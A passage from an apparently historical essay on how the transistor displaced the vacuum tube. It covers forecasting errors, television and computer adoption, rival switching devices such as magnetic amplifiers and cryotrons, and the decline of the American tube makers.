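The line is off by 15 percentage points in 1966 and by 34 in 1970. The second error is worse than its size suggests, because the share fell, which should never happen.

The slowdown was already visible in the figures by 1962. A straight line needs a constant *b*, but the year-to-year value fell from 0.63 between 1957 and 1958 to 0.27 between 1961 and 1962. A line through the two end points hides this decline. Using only the latest year's slope would have correctly predicted 66 percent for 1966, but mostly by luck, since the same slope gives 85 percent for 1970.

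Colour television explains part of the 1966 shortfall in the transistor's share. *The Color Television Industry*, an investment analysis from that year, forecast that manufacturers would build 4.5 to 4.7 million colour sets, 80 percent more than in 1965. Nearly all of them needed tubes. If each used only 16, as one new set combining tubes and transistors did, they took about 74 million tubes, a fifth of the year's shipments. Without those tubes, the transistor's share would have been 71 percent, so colour television accounts for at least a third of the shortfall. It also helps explain why tube makers shipped as many tubes in 1966 as in 1962, after an apparent dip in 1963.

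### What a share of unit sales leaves out

The EIA's figures do not fit the curve's assumption that tubes and transistors competed for a fixed set of jobs. Between 1957 and 1966, annual tube sales fell by 95 million while annual transistor sales grew by 677 million. Even if one transistor replaced each lost tube sale, that would account for only one in seven of the additional transistors. Tube sales might have grown without the transistor, so the true number of replacements could be higher, but much of the growth must have come from equipment that nobody would have built with tubes, or from circuits that needed several transistors in place of one tube.

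Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce a breakdown of where the transistors went in 1963:

| Use | Transistor sales, 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Military and space | 119.2 |
| Computers | 41.6 |
| Other industrial equipment | 50.7 |
| Car radios | 20.6 |
| Portable radios | 12.6 |
| Electronic organs and hearing aids | 7.3 |
| Television | 0.3 |
| Total | 252.3 |

The total is probably too low, since a Commerce Department count for the same year was $311.7 million. Even so, consumer goods took only about a sixth of the transistors by value, though they were the largest market for tubes. For much of the 1960s, sales of the two devices were growing and shrinking in different industries, and the combined share averaged those industries together.

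Robinson raises a similar objection to simple models of competition between technologies in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*. She argues that technologies also complement one another and develop together, and that these effects are probably as important as competition. Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, accepts that the curves fit past cases very well, but points out that nobody could argue rigorously that future cases would follow them, because the rules lacked a theoretical basis. The tube figures support his point, since the formula describes 1957 to 1962 tolerably but fails within four years.

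After 1966 the count of transistors became a poor measure, because sales figures for discrete transistors leave out those inside integrated circuits. When an integrated circuit replaces discrete transistors, the change shows up on the substitution curve as a loss for the transistor. In 1965 the television maker Admiral was planning to use one integrated circuit to decode the colour signal in a portable set. According to Electronics' *Anxiety Amid Affluence* (1965), the chip would replace every component previously used for that job, along with two other transistors and their circuitry.

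Rising imports, rather than integrated circuits, explain most of the fall in American transistor shipments from 706 million in 1966 to 312 million in 1970. The Tariff Commission reports that transistor imports rose from 262 million to 602 million over the same years. By 1970 they came largely from Hong Kong, Ireland, Mexico and Singapore, and many contained American parts assembled abroad. With imports added and exports subtracted, American use of discrete transistors was about 900 million in both 1966 and 1969, with a dip in between. Use then fell to 665 million in 1970, when the economy was weak and people bought fewer televisions.

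Measured by American use instead of American production, the transistor's share was 68 percent in 1966 and 75 percent in 1970. This removes the apparent reversal, but the share is still far below the 97 percent on the fitted line. Integrated circuits probably explain some of this gap, because the market for discrete transistors had stopped growing while the electronics market had not. Meanwhile, tube makers lost half their remaining sales in four years, a drop that does not show up in the transistor's share of American shipments.

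### Why television came last

American television makers spent $0.3 million on transistors in 1963, enough to buy about 300,000 at the average price. Sony's eight-inch all-transistor portable, announced in 1960, used 23 transistors, according to Television Digest. At 23 per set, the American industry bought enough for about 13,000 sets. The president of Motorola's consumer division expected sales of 7.5 million sets that year.

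Tubes still had a respectable case at the start of the 1960s. In 1959 seven American tube makers, including RCA, General Electric, Raytheon and Westinghouse, formed the Electron Tube Information Council to fight the inroads of semiconductors (Television Digest, 1960). In 1960 the council published a 66-page booklet, *Tubes and Transistors: A Comparative Study*, for engineers and managers choosing between the two. The council argued that transistors of the same type varied too much and that engineers had rushed into "misapplication, waste and degraded performance", while tubes were still getting smaller, cheaper and more reliable, and cathodes without heaters were on the way. The industry could point to new products such as RCA's nuvistor, a thimble-sized tube of metal and ceramic, and General Electric's Compactron, which put the working parts of several tubes into one bulb. EEJournal's *When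 Tubes were Better than Transistors* calls the booklet a hatchet job, and Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* calls its facts cherry-picked but accepts the complaint about variation. The council was also right about price, since the average germanium transistor cost $1.70 in 1960 and the average tube 84 cents. But it was comparing a mature device with an immature one and wrongly expected the gap to last; by 1965 the transistor was cheaper.

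The low average price of transistors did not extend to the few that a television needed most. A television with a picture tube draws its image by sweeping a beam of electrons across the screen, line by line. The deflection circuits move the beam by switching large currents through magnetic coils very quickly. In the usual design, the same stage also supplies the high voltage that accelerates the electrons, which was about 25,000 volts in a colour set of 1965. Warren Letsinger of Delco Radio, a General Motors division that made transistors, told Electronics that no single economical device could handle the job. One experimental transistor could, but it cost $100. Two of Delco's own transistors in series would also work, at about $8 each, but they would run close to their limits and have to switch at exactly the same moment.

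The tuner, which picks one station out of many, caused a different argument. J. E. Brown, head of engineering at Zenith, said that transistors would only degrade it, because they let a strong station interfere with the one the viewer wanted. Raymond Osborn of Oak Electronetics, the largest supplier of television tuners, replied that his firm had already made more than 100,000 transistor tuners for colour sets, and that they matched tube tuners in noise and amplification. Osborn had a commercial interest in defending them, but both men could have been right, because noise and amplification are separate measurements from the interference Brown described.

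Most television manufacturers settled on hybrid sets. In June 1965 Philco announced a 19-inch colour set with 32 semiconductors and 16 tubes. Designers usually started by putting transistors in the low-voltage sound and control circuits and left tubes in the high-voltage stages. They had to keep tubes in the most demanding stage, whereas hybrid car radios had used transistors in the powerful output stage.

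A hybrid television gave the buyer fairly little for its higher price. Philco suggested about $450 for its 19-inch hybrid, when its 21-inch all-tube set sold for about $370. Admiral's engineers expected their hybrid to use 160 watts instead of 265 and to be twice as reliable. For a set that ran five hours a day, this would have saved about 190 kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly $6 at an assumed three cents each. Several engineers thought that hybrids should cost only 5 to 10 percent more than tube sets. Even then, lower electricity bills would have taken three to six years to cover the difference, while battery savings could cover it in less than a year for the owner of a portable radio. Size and power use mattered little in a living-room set. They mattered more in small portables that could run on batteries, such as Sony's, and in a six-inch Japanese set that went on sale in the United States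 for $149.95 in 1963.

The manufacturers had little commercial reason to hurry either, since demand for colour sets in 1965 was 30 percent more than they could produce. Thirteen large companies were still planning sets with semiconductors, including some whose engineers thought it was too soon. Zenith planned hybrids despite Brown's objections. Admiral wanted to look progressive, and an engineer at Muntz TV thought the word "transistor" alone was worth $30 or more to buyers. Sylvania, one of the seven sponsors of the 1960 booklet, rejected hybrids as a halfway measure and planned an all-transistor set for 1967.

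Tube shipments fell from 361 million in 1966 to 185 million in 1970. The Tariff Commission attributes the drop to transistors in new televisions and to lower American television production. Lower television production alone cannot explain it, since American makers shipped a third fewer sets in 1970 than in 1966, while tube shipments fell by about half.

### The uses that tubes kept

Receiving tubes were only one branch of the tube business. *1974 Market Forecast* (Electronics, January 1974) showed the market for receiving tubes declining from $226.5 million a year to a projected $120 million, while the total for all electron tubes rose from $872 million to about $1.1 billion. The total includes television picture tubes and the large tubes that generate high-power radio waves, which transistors could not yet replace.

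Picture tubes lasted until flat screens displaced them in the 2000s. High-power tubes have lasted longer because they handle heat better. A transistor has to carry its current and get rid of its heat within a small piece of crystal, and the thin layers it needs for high frequencies withstand less voltage. In a large tube, the electrons cross empty space and give up their leftover energy in a block of metal, which can be as big as necessary and water-cooled.

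The klystron is a good example. An incoming signal speeds up some electrons in a beam and slows others, so the fast ones catch up with the slow ones and form bunches. The bunches then pass through a metal cavity, where they give up energy as a much stronger radio wave at the signal's frequency. Electronics (1960) put a megawatt klystron for missile-detecting radar on its cover the same year the tube makers published their booklet. Klystrons still drive particle accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Many communications satellites transmit through travelling-wave tubes, which also amplify a signal by taking energy from an electron beam.

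The most common vacuum tube still in use is the magnetron, which produces the microwaves in a microwave oven. It is cheap and efficient, and cooking does not require the precise control over the wave that a transistor could provide. Transistors have continued to replace other microwave tubes, particularly in radar, where designers can combine the output of thousands of small amplifiers. Small receiving-type tubes remain in production mainly for guitar amplifiers and expensive audio equipment, whose buyers like the distortion the tubes produce.

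## Computers, and the successors that lost

Computer designers gave up tubes much faster than television makers did. The Computer History Museum's *1953* reports that the first transistor computer ran in November 1953 and that new designs used transistors throughout by 1960. At that point, American television makers were still building nearly every set with tubes.

The biggest difference between computers and televisions was the number of devices that had to work at once. A dead tube in a television meant a missed evening's viewing, but in a computer it could spoil hours of calculation and leave a very expensive machine idle.

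### Failures and the number of tubes

If a tube has a mean life of *L* hours and its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age, its failure rate is 1/*L* per hour. A machine that needs all of its *n* tubes fails *n* times as often, so its mean time between failures is *L*/*n*. The table assumes an *L* of 10,000 hours for ordinary tubes and 100,000 hours for very good ones.

| Equipment | Tubes | Time between failures, *L* = 10,000 hours | Time between failures, *L* = 100,000 hours |
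|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid | 3 | 3,333 hours | 33,333 hours |
| Television | 20 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Ferranti Mark I, a British computer of 1951 | 4,000 | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| RCA BIZMAC, an American computer of 1956 | 25,000 | 24 minutes | 4 hours |

The lower figure is about right for televisions. At that figure, a set that ran five hours a day would need between three and four new tubes a year, and in 1957 American tube makers sold about four replacement tubes for every television in the country, though some went into radios. Tubes in computers failed less often, because manufacturers made special types for computers and operators often left the heaters on to avoid the strain of warming up. ENIAC's later record of about one failure every two days implies an *L* of about 840,000 hours, or 96 years. Tubes wear out, so none would have lasted that long, but the figure does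 describe how rarely they failed in normal service.

The chance of finishing a job of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*nt*/*L*). For an eight-hour job on 4,000 tubes, the chance is 4 percent with the ordinary tubes and 73 percent with the very good ones. With ten times as many of the very good tubes, it falls back to 4 percent.

Heat added to the expense. In *50th Anniversary of Transistor Computer*, Dick Grimsdale, who built the first transistor computer as a research student at Manchester University, recalls that the Ferranti Mark I filled a large room and drew 27 kilowatts. Everett Calhoun of the Stanford Research Institute toured computer laboratories in 20 countries in 1956. He reported in the *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1957) that a UNIVAC in Frankfurt had needed a new building with air conditioning and a special power supply.

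Electricity probably mattered less than lost time. At three cents a kilowatt-hour, running the Ferranti's 27 kilowatts around the clock cost about $7,100 a year. An owner who wrote off a $2.9 million computer over five years spent $580,000 a year on it, so losing a tenth of its working time wasted $58,000 a year. Even if that computer drew four times the Ferranti's power, its electricity would have cost only about half as much as the lost time.

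Computers were also easier to redesign than televisions. A computer repeats a few simple circuits thousands of times, so engineers who had worked out a good transistor switch could use it almost everywhere. None of those switches had to handle a picture tube's 25,000 volts. IBM brought out large scientific machines in 1952, 1954 and 1958, and each new design gave its engineers a chance to change switching devices. Computers had few buyers, and many were military or government laboratories that would pay for speed. IBM made 123 Model 704s and 45 Model 709s, while television makers sold millions of sets a year.

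There were also too few computers for their switch to transistors to show up in the tube industry's sales figures. A thousand computers with 6,000 tubes each would have contained six million tubes, or 1.3 percent of the number American makers sold in 1957.

### From Manchester to the IBM 7090

Grimsdale and Douglas Webb, working under Tom Kilburn, ran their prototype on 16 November 1953. It had 92 point-contact transistors and 550 diodes, which are semiconductor devices that let current through in one direction. Transistors were then less reliable than tubes, according to the University of Manchester's *The Transistor Computer*, but the group expected them to become smaller, faster and more dependable. A larger version followed in April 1955, with 200 transistors and 1,300 diodes, and averaged only an hour and a half between errors.

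If the transistors caused all of those errors, each one averaged an error every 300 hours, far worse than the tube's 10,000 hours. Diodes and other parts may have caused some of the errors, and an error did not necessarily mean that a component had failed. Still, the early transistor's greatest weakness was reliability, which was what computers needed most. Its advantage was that it used less power. The 1955 machine drew 150 watts, and the Ferranti drew 180 times as much, but that comparison overstates the transistor's advantage because the 1955 machine was slower and kept even its running totals on a rotating magnetic drum.

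The Computer History Museum reports that the 1955 version had 250 junction transistors. But the university says it used point-contact transistors, and that Metropolitan-Vickers, the Manchester firm that adopted the design, made the change to junction transistors. The firm completed its version in 1956 and made six, all for its own use. Grimsdale remembers these machines as reliable.

Bell Labs built TRADIC for the US Air Force in 1954, with about 700 point-contact transistors and more than 10,000 diodes. It performed a million operations a second and used less than 100 watts. A lighter version with junction transistors later flew in a C-131, where it handled navigation and bombing.

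The American company Philco developed the surface-barrier transistor in 1953. It was the first type of transistor fast enough to compete with tubes, according to History of Information's *The So-Called "Second Generation" of Computers are Introduced*. In April 1956 engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used Philco's transistors in the TX-0, which ran at five million steps a second. That December J. L. Maddox, who was working on a computer called Transac, said that no transistor had yet failed after installation. But Transac was only about 80 percent finished, and nobody had tested its memory.

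IBM's dates cause confusion because the company announced its machines long before it delivered them.

| IBM machine | Announced | First delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | April 1955 | December 1957 |
| 7070 | September 1958 | April 1960 |
| 7090 | December 1958 | November 1959 |

The IBM 608 was a calculator rather than a stored-program computer, because its users set up each calculation by plugging wires into a panel. It took up half the space of a comparable tube model and used 90 percent less power, according to IBM's description, reproduced in *The IBM 608 Calculator* (da Cruz, 2001). IBM delivered only a few dozen.

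IBM delivered the first two 7090s on November 30, 1959. Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* gives the month of first shipment, and the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 30th* gives the day. IT History Society's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System* dates the first installation to December 1959, which is consistent with a November delivery because a machine that size took time to set up. The popular account that dates the 7090 to 1955 is therefore four years too early, and may have confused it with the 608. General Electric's 210 was available five months before the 7090, although Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 7090* calls the 7090 the first commercial computer with transistor logic.

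In 1957, before any of these computers arrived, IBM adopted a policy of using solid-state circuits in all new development and announcing no more commercial machines that relied mainly on tubes, according to History of Information. The policy did not stop machines already on the way, so IBM still delivered the tube-based 709 in 1958. The 7090 replaced it the next year and ran six times as fast. History of Computer Communications reports that no firm that began making transistor computers ever went back to tubes.

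### Agreement about the tube, disagreement about its successor

Computer engineers had largely given up on the tube by the end of 1956. Summing up their conference in New York that December, John Carr of the University of Michigan said that the tube's burial was long overdue, but that there was "violent disagreement" about what should replace it. Calhoun had found that most of the engineers he met in Europe thought it foolish to start building a tube machine.

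The conference chairman, James Weiner of Remington Rand Univac, expected digital computers to stop using tubes soon, except perhaps in extreme temperatures and similar conditions. He said the coming machines would use "either the transistor or the magnetic amplifier". Other speakers presented purely magnetic circuits, circuits that combined magnetic cores with diodes, and a superconducting switch. The American government was also funding research on miniature gas-filled tubes.

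### The magnetic amplifier

A magnetic amplifier has a coil of wire around a ring of magnetic metal. Alternating current in the coil keeps changing the ring's magnetism, which induces a voltage that opposes the current, so little of it gets through. Once the ring holds as much magnetism as it can, a state called saturation, its magnetism stops changing, the opposing voltage disappears and the current passes almost freely. A second coil has many turns, so a small direct current in it can push the ring into or out of saturation, switching the larger current on or off.

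The magnetic amplifier has no filament to burn out. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Vacuum Tube's Forgotten Rival*, American engineers considered it obsolete from the 1920s until after the Second World War, when they discovered how much the German military had used it. The Germans had developed a very pure nickel-iron alloy that changed sharply between its two magnetic states. The US Naval Ordnance Laboratory learned to make the alloy by 1948.

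Speed was the difficulty, partly because a changing magnetic field induces wasteful currents in thick metal. Sperry Rand, which made the UNIVAC computers, reduced these currents in its Ferractors, introduced in 1956, by using metal tape about three thousandths of a millimetre thick. Each Ferractor had a dozen turns of this tape around a bobbin 2.5 millimetres across, and could switch several million times a second. In a press release that year, quoted in History of Computer Communications, the company predicted that such devices would make both tubes and transistors obsolete.

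Sperry Rand had some evidence in favor of magnetic amplifiers. Seymour Cray, later famous for his supercomputers, built two equivalent test machines there to choose the parts for a computer that would guide the Titan nuclear missile. The machine with magnetic amplifiers performed slightly better than the one with transistors, but the company chose transistors because they were improving quickly.

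Magnetic amplifiers reached the market in the UNIVAC Solid State, which Sperry Rand announced in December 1958. The computer used about 3,000 of them for its main logic, along with 700 transistors and 20 tubes, and the company sold hundreds of the machines. It is an exception to the museum's statement that new designs were fully transistorized by 1960. In a smaller venture, the Swedish industrialist Axel Wenner-Gren promised the US Federal Reserve Board a magnetic-amplifier computer in 15 months. The board paid $231,800, but his engineers never got the machine to work.

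Sperry Rand's most expensive trouble was with LARC, a computer for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The company won the contract in September 1955, with an estimated cost of $2.85 million and delivery due in February 1958. J. Presper Eckert told the 1956 conference that the design relied entirely on existing components. But magnetic amplifiers proved too slow for the logic, and the engineers had to redesign it with transistors. LARC arrived in June 1960, more than two years late, and cost $19 million.

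History of Computer Communications calls the choice of magnetic amplifiers a key mistake, but that choice cannot account for the whole $16 million overrun. LARC was also meant to run a hundred times faster than existing scientific computers, with separate processors for arithmetic and for handling data. IBM, which had lost the LARC contract, sold the Los Alamos laboratory a similarly ambitious machine called Stretch. Stretch used transistors from the start but still fell well short of its speed target when it arrived in 1961. IBM could at least reuse its transistor circuits in the 7090. Sperry Rand did not introduce a commercial transistor computer, the UNIVAC 490, until December 1961.

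Transistors had far more customers than magnetic amplifiers, which sold mainly for military and industrial controls. Makers of radios, hearing aids and missiles were all buying transistors, and prices were falling fast. Manufacturers also had to wind a coil for each magnetic amplifier, whereas the planar process made transistors in batches.

By the mid-1960s transistors had taken over computer logic but not yet memory, where magnetism succeeded. A small magnetic ring stays magnetized in one direction or the other after the power goes off, so it can store a 0 or a 1. Manufacturers were by then making billions of these rings for computer memories, at a fraction of a cent each.

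### The parametron and the cryotron

Eiichi Goto, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, invented the parametron in 1954. It was a circuit made of a ferrite-core coil and a capacitor, and it oscillated at half the frequency of its power supply. The oscillation could settle into either of two phases, half a cycle apart, which represented 0 and 1. A weak input signal determined the phase, and with three inputs the device followed the majority.

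Parametrons were cheap and rarely failed, which appealed to Japanese engineers when good transistors were scarce and expensive. Universities and companies in Japan built several computers with them in the late 1950s. But the machines used a lot of power, and they could run only tens of thousands of steps a second because each oscillation took time to build up and die away. Once fast transistors became affordable, parametrons had few advantages left.

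The cryotron, which Dudley Buck developed at MIT, was a wire cooled in liquid helium until it lost all electrical resistance. A current in a second wire, wound around the first, created a magnetic field that restored the resistance. One current could therefore switch another in a very small device that used hardly any power. Speakers at the 1956 conference proposed a cryotron memory that would find one item among half a million in about ten microseconds.

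Cryotrons had to be cooled with liquid helium, which was expensive, so they made sense only in a machine large enough to justify the cooling plant. The original wire cryotrons were also slow. Researchers made faster ones from thin metal films but had trouble making them uniform, and by the early 1960s integrated circuits were also small and worked at room temperature.

### What the tube's defect could predict

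Engineers in 1956 wanted ever larger computers, and the *L*/*n* calculation gave them good reason to expect that tubes would disappear from those machines. Television makers didn't face the same pressure because the number of tubes in a set stayed small, so the defect was little help in predicting what they would do.

Even for computers, nobody could have used the calculation to predict when tubes would be replaced. ENIAC's operators knew about the problem in 1946, but they had nothing better to use, and more than a decade passed before transistor computers went on sale. By 1956 it was much safer to forecast a replacement because several alternatives already worked in laboratories.

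If anything, the tube's defect favoured the magnetic amplifier over the transistor. The magnetic amplifier had no filament and was already known for surviving harsh conditions, while Manchester's transistor machine was making an error every hour and a half. A careful observer might still reasonably have bet on the transistor, because so many other industries were paying to improve it. But Sperry Rand's own comparison came out slightly against it, and the planar process and the integrated circuit, which later put the transistor far ahead, did not yet exist.

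## What happened to the tube makers

Sperry Rand lost several years by backing the wrong successor to the tube. The American tube makers chose the transistor, and most were producing it by 1953, but they lost the lead to firms that had never made receiving tubes.

Writers on business strategy often tell this story as a warning. *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), by the consultant Richard Foster, compares the ten leading American tube makers of 1955, headed by RCA, Sylvania and General Electric, with the leading semiconductor makers of later years. Hardly any of the tube makers appear in the last lists. Some firms lost their lead in semiconductors but went on selling them for decades, others gave up components but carried on with radar or light bulbs, and others ceased to exist. These outcomes sometimes came decades apart. People who repeat the ranking tend to conclude that the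 transistor eliminated the tube makers, without distinguishing between these outcomes.

### Losing the lead

The tube makers General Electric, Sylvania and Raytheon were already making germanium diodes in the 1940s. EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* reports that Raytheon made its first transistors within months of Bell's, using germanium salvaged from Sylvania diodes, and that Sylvania was offering a transistor by 1949. RCA, another tube maker, tried to work around Bell's patents because it much preferred selling licences to buying them. In November 1952 it held its own symposium to teach its licensees about transistors.

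Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce a ranking that Mackintosh published in 1978. It covers American firms that sold semiconductors on the open market, so it leaves out IBM and AT&T, which made semiconductors for their own use. An asterisk marks a firm that also made tubes.

| Rank | 1955, transistors | 1960, semiconductors | 1965, semiconductors | 1975, integrated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
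| 1 | Hughes | Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments | Texas Instruments |
| 2 | Transitron | Transitron | Motorola | Fairchild |
| 3 | Philco* | Philco* | Fairchild | National |
| 4 | Sylvania* | General Electric* | General Instrument | Intel |
| 5 | Texas Instruments | RCA* | General Electric* | Motorola |
| 6 | General Electric* | Motorola | RCA* | Rockwell |
| 7 | RCA* | Clevite | Sprague | General Instrument |
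| 8 | Westinghouse* | Fairchild | Philco-Ford* | RCA* |
| 9 | Motorola | Hughes | Transitron | Signetics (owned by Philips*) |
| 10 | Clevite | Sylvania* | Raytheon* | American Microsystems |

American tube makers held five of the ten places in 1955 and four in both 1960 and 1965. By 1975 RCA was the only one left, though Signetics, also on the list, belonged to the Dutch tube maker Philips. Part of the drop occurs because the 1975 column, unlike the earlier ones, covers only integrated circuits. General Electric is missing from that column, but EEJournal reports that the company stayed in semiconductors until 1988.

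Two of the other five firms on the 1955 list, Texas Instruments and Motorola, were still listed in 1975, compared with one of the five tube makers. A difference of one firm is too small to show that making tubes was a handicap. But, more strikingly, none of the top seven firms on the 1975 list had made receiving tubes.

John Tilton's figures for 1959, which Langlois and Steinmueller also reproduce, are better evidence because they cover the whole industry in a single year. Tilton counts Western Electric and eight tube makers as the old firms.

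| 1959 | Old firms | New firms |
|---|---|---|
| Government research funds | $12.7 million (78%) | $3.5 million (22%) |
| Companies' own research funds | $27.2 million (50%) | $26.8 million (50%) |
| Semiconductor sales | $149.5 million (37%) | $252.1 million (63%) |
| Research per dollar of sales | 27 cents | 12 cents |

The old firms had lost the lead by 1959, although they had not neglected research. Even excluding government funding, they spent 18 cents on research for every dollar of sales, while the new firms spent 11 cents. Western Electric probably raises the old firms' figure, because AT&T did research for its telephone network and, for legal reasons, sold few semiconductors to outsiders, so the tube makers' own ratio may have been lower.

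The government favoured established firms much more when it paid for research than when it bought products. New firms made 69 percent of sales to the military, leaving established firms with 31 percent. If the military took about 45 percent of the industry's output, established firms had roughly 42 percent of the civilian market. Time's *Transistor Transition* reported a similar split in 1958. RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer goods, which did not need close tolerances, while smaller firms led in many of the better devices.

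### From Cincinnati to the end of RCA

RCA stayed in the rankings longest. Its tube plant in Cincinnati closed about fifteen years before the company lost its independence.

In March 1971 the union at the plant asked the government for adjustment assistance, which was aid for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. The law required that tariff cuts be the main cause of the increase in imports, and that the imports be the main cause of the unemployment. The United States Tariff Commission found against the workers in May. Two commissioners pointed out that the large tariff cuts, from 35 percent to 12.5 percent, were twenty to thirty years old, and they thought the recent cut to 7 percent was too small to matter much.

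In explaining the job losses, a third commissioner, George Moore, cited the weak economy of 1970, a strike that had stopped production for more than three months that summer, and a move to solid-state equipment that had been hurting tube sales for a decade or more. He accepted that imports had contributed to RCA's decision but did not think they were the major factor.

The trade figures support him on tubes, imports of which fell from 82 million in 1966 to 47 million in 1970. But imports of televisions rose from 1.5 million to 4.5 million over the same years, or from 12 to 37 percent of the sets Americans bought, and each one took the place of a set that might have contained RCA tubes. The transistor helped to close the plant, but other causes, including these imported televisions, contributed a good deal. The plant had also made a few types of transistors for a short time.

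The closure mattered far more to the workers than to RCA's finances. In 1970, all American manufacturers together shipped $166 million worth of receiving tubes, while RCA's sales were $3.3 billion. Even if RCA had made every one of those tubes, they would have brought in only 5 percent of its revenue.

RCA's later troubles had little to do with receiving tubes. Langlois, in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, connects them with RCA's easy money from patents, including $96 million from television patents between 1952 and 1956, which he argues freed managers from market discipline. RCA's laboratories shifted towards basic research, the company lost heavily on computers, and from 1966 it bought businesses outside electronics, including Random House, a car-rental firm and makers of frozen food and carpets. Meanwhile, Japanese manufacturers were learning to make televisions more cheaply. In 1986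 General Electric took over RCA's television business and the NBC network, and soon traded the electronics part to Thomson of France for a medical equipment business.

### The other tube makers

Sylvania merged with General Telephone in 1959 to form GTE. It dropped out of the top ten semiconductor makers after 1960, but EEJournal reports that it kept selling tubes until the 1980s. It also built a successful business selling replacement semiconductors for repairs. The Sylvania name is still used on lamps, the firm's original product.

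Philco ranked third in semiconductors when Ford bought it in 1961. EEJournal gives both 1963 and 1971 as the year Philco left the semiconductor business, but 1971 is more plausible, since Philco-Ford still ranked eighth in 1965. By 1981 Philips had acquired what remained of both Philco and Sylvania in consumer electronics, according to Langlois, while Ford kept Philco's aerospace work until 1990.

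EEJournal says Raytheon left semiconductors in 1962, but that can only be true of part of the business, because the firm was tenth in the 1965 ranking. The company had made radar during the war and later became one of America's largest defence contractors.

Westinghouse put great effort into transistors. By the end of 1954 it had released more new types of junction transistor than any other manufacturer, but by 1960 it was no longer in the top ten. The company lasted until the 1990s, when bad loans at its finance subsidiary cost it a billion dollars. It then bought the broadcaster CBS, took that name and sold its other businesses.

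The claim that the transistor eliminated the tube makers fits the smaller specialists better. National Union, a tube maker since 1929, was selling transistors by 1953 and stopped in 1954. CBS-Hytron, which had made tubes since 1921, supplied germanium transistors to IBM and ceased operations in 1961. Tung-Sol, a major tube manufacturer by the 1930s, announced its first commercial transistors in 1954. It merged with Wagner Electric in 1966, and Studebaker bought the combined firm a year later. Tung-Sol's semiconductor business disappeared at some point, and its tube production seems to have ended in the early 1970s. A factory in Russia now makes tubes under the Tung-Sol name for audio enthusiasts. Even in Tung-Sol's case, the transistor may not be the whole explanation, because the company also made car headlamps and had been looking for a partner in car parts since 1963.

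The Tariff Commission still counted about seven large tube producers in 1971, after several years of decline. Most had many plants and products, so they had other things to sell when the tube market shrank.

### The newcomers that failed

Comparing the tube makers of 1955 with the semiconductor leaders of 1975 leaves out most of the firms that tried to replace the tube makers. Time magazine counted 81 companies that had entered the semiconductor business in the ten years after the transistor's discovery. Fifty had given up or were losing ground quickly, and only about a dozen were competing strongly.

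By that standard, the tube makers were holding on fairly well. EEJournal traces nine of them: RCA, General Electric, Sylvania, Philco, Raytheon, Westinghouse, CBS-Hytron, Tung-Sol and National Union. Only National Union had stopped making transistors by 1958. The comparison is rough, since Time's 81 companies probably include some of these nine, and its fifty include firms that were only slipping. But a firm with income from tubes, radios or turbines could afford to lose money on transistors for longer than a start-up could.

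General Transistor was one of the newcomers that Time admired. The engineer Herman Fialkov started it in 1954 with $105,000, despite advice that only giant firms could hold a market. He specialised in transistors for computers, and sales rose from $1.1 million in 1956 to $3.3 million in 1957. Industry experts expected a shakeout to leave six or seven major producers, and Fialkov expected to survive it. EEJournal reports that General Instrument absorbed his company and shut it in 1960. General Instrument ranked fourth in semiconductors five years later, so some of what Fialkov built may have survived there.

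The shakeout did come, although many small firms survived. The Tariff Commission counted about 40 American companies making transistors in 1971, but three of them produced a large part of the output.

### Explanations for the lost lead

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson introduced the term "competence-destroying" for a change that makes a firm's existing knowledge and skills obsolete. The transistor seems a clear case, since skill in building grids and heated cathodes is little help in growing crystals. The early exits of National Union and CBS-Hytron fit this explanation.

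The larger tube makers knew how to make semiconductors but failed to keep the market. *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) lists eight major transistor innovations between 1951 and 1960. General Electric was responsible for the alloy-junction transistor of 1952 and Philco for the surface-barrier transistor of 1954. Western Electric had a part in four more. Tube makers were still contributing in the 1960s. Sylvania was among the firms that introduced transistor-transistor logic, a fast and cheap kind of digital circuit, in 1964. In 1969 RCA brought out complementary MOS circuits, which pair two opposite types of transistor to save power and which later became the basis of most chips.

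Langlois and Steinmueller accept only part of Tushman and Anderson's description. They argue that the transistor destroyed the competence of a firm's tube operations but enhanced that of the firm as a whole, because most tube makers were diversified companies that also built complete electronic systems, such as radios and radar, and benefited from a better component. This explains why these firms took up the transistor so quickly and did much of the work in large research laboratories, but not why they fell behind.

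Langlois and Steinmueller cite a 1980 study by Wilson, Ashton and Egan, which emphasised how much attention management gave to semiconductors. Semiconductors dominated strategy at Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola, but at the big electrical companies they were a small division with less autonomy. The sales figures make this explanation plausible. Tilton's nine old firms averaged less than $17 million each in semiconductor sales in 1959, a minor line for a company like General Electric. Texas Instruments' total sales were about $90 million in 1958, so its managers could hardly ignore the transistor.

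Government contracts may have made the problem worse. The armed services paid for several schemes to miniaturise circuits, and all of them lost to the privately developed integrated circuit. RCA and Westinghouse were the most involved in these schemes, and Westinghouse assigned about 50 professionals to one of them. But Westinghouse could spare the people partly because it was already behind, so the contracts could have been as much a result of its weak position as a cause.

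Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel compared tubes with other threatened technologies, such as steam locomotives, in *Strategic Responses to Technological Threats* (1976). Most of the firms they studied invested in the new technology while continuing to improve the old one, and few won a lasting position in the new one. The tube makers did both. RCA, for example, was selling transistors from 1953 and was still bringing out new tubes, such as the nuvistor, around 1960. Dividing their money does not seem to have left their transistor work short of funds. By Tilton's figures, the old firms spent $39.9 million on semiconductor research in 1959, counting government funds, and the new firms spent $30.3 million. Dividing their attention may still have hurt them, but that is harder to measure.

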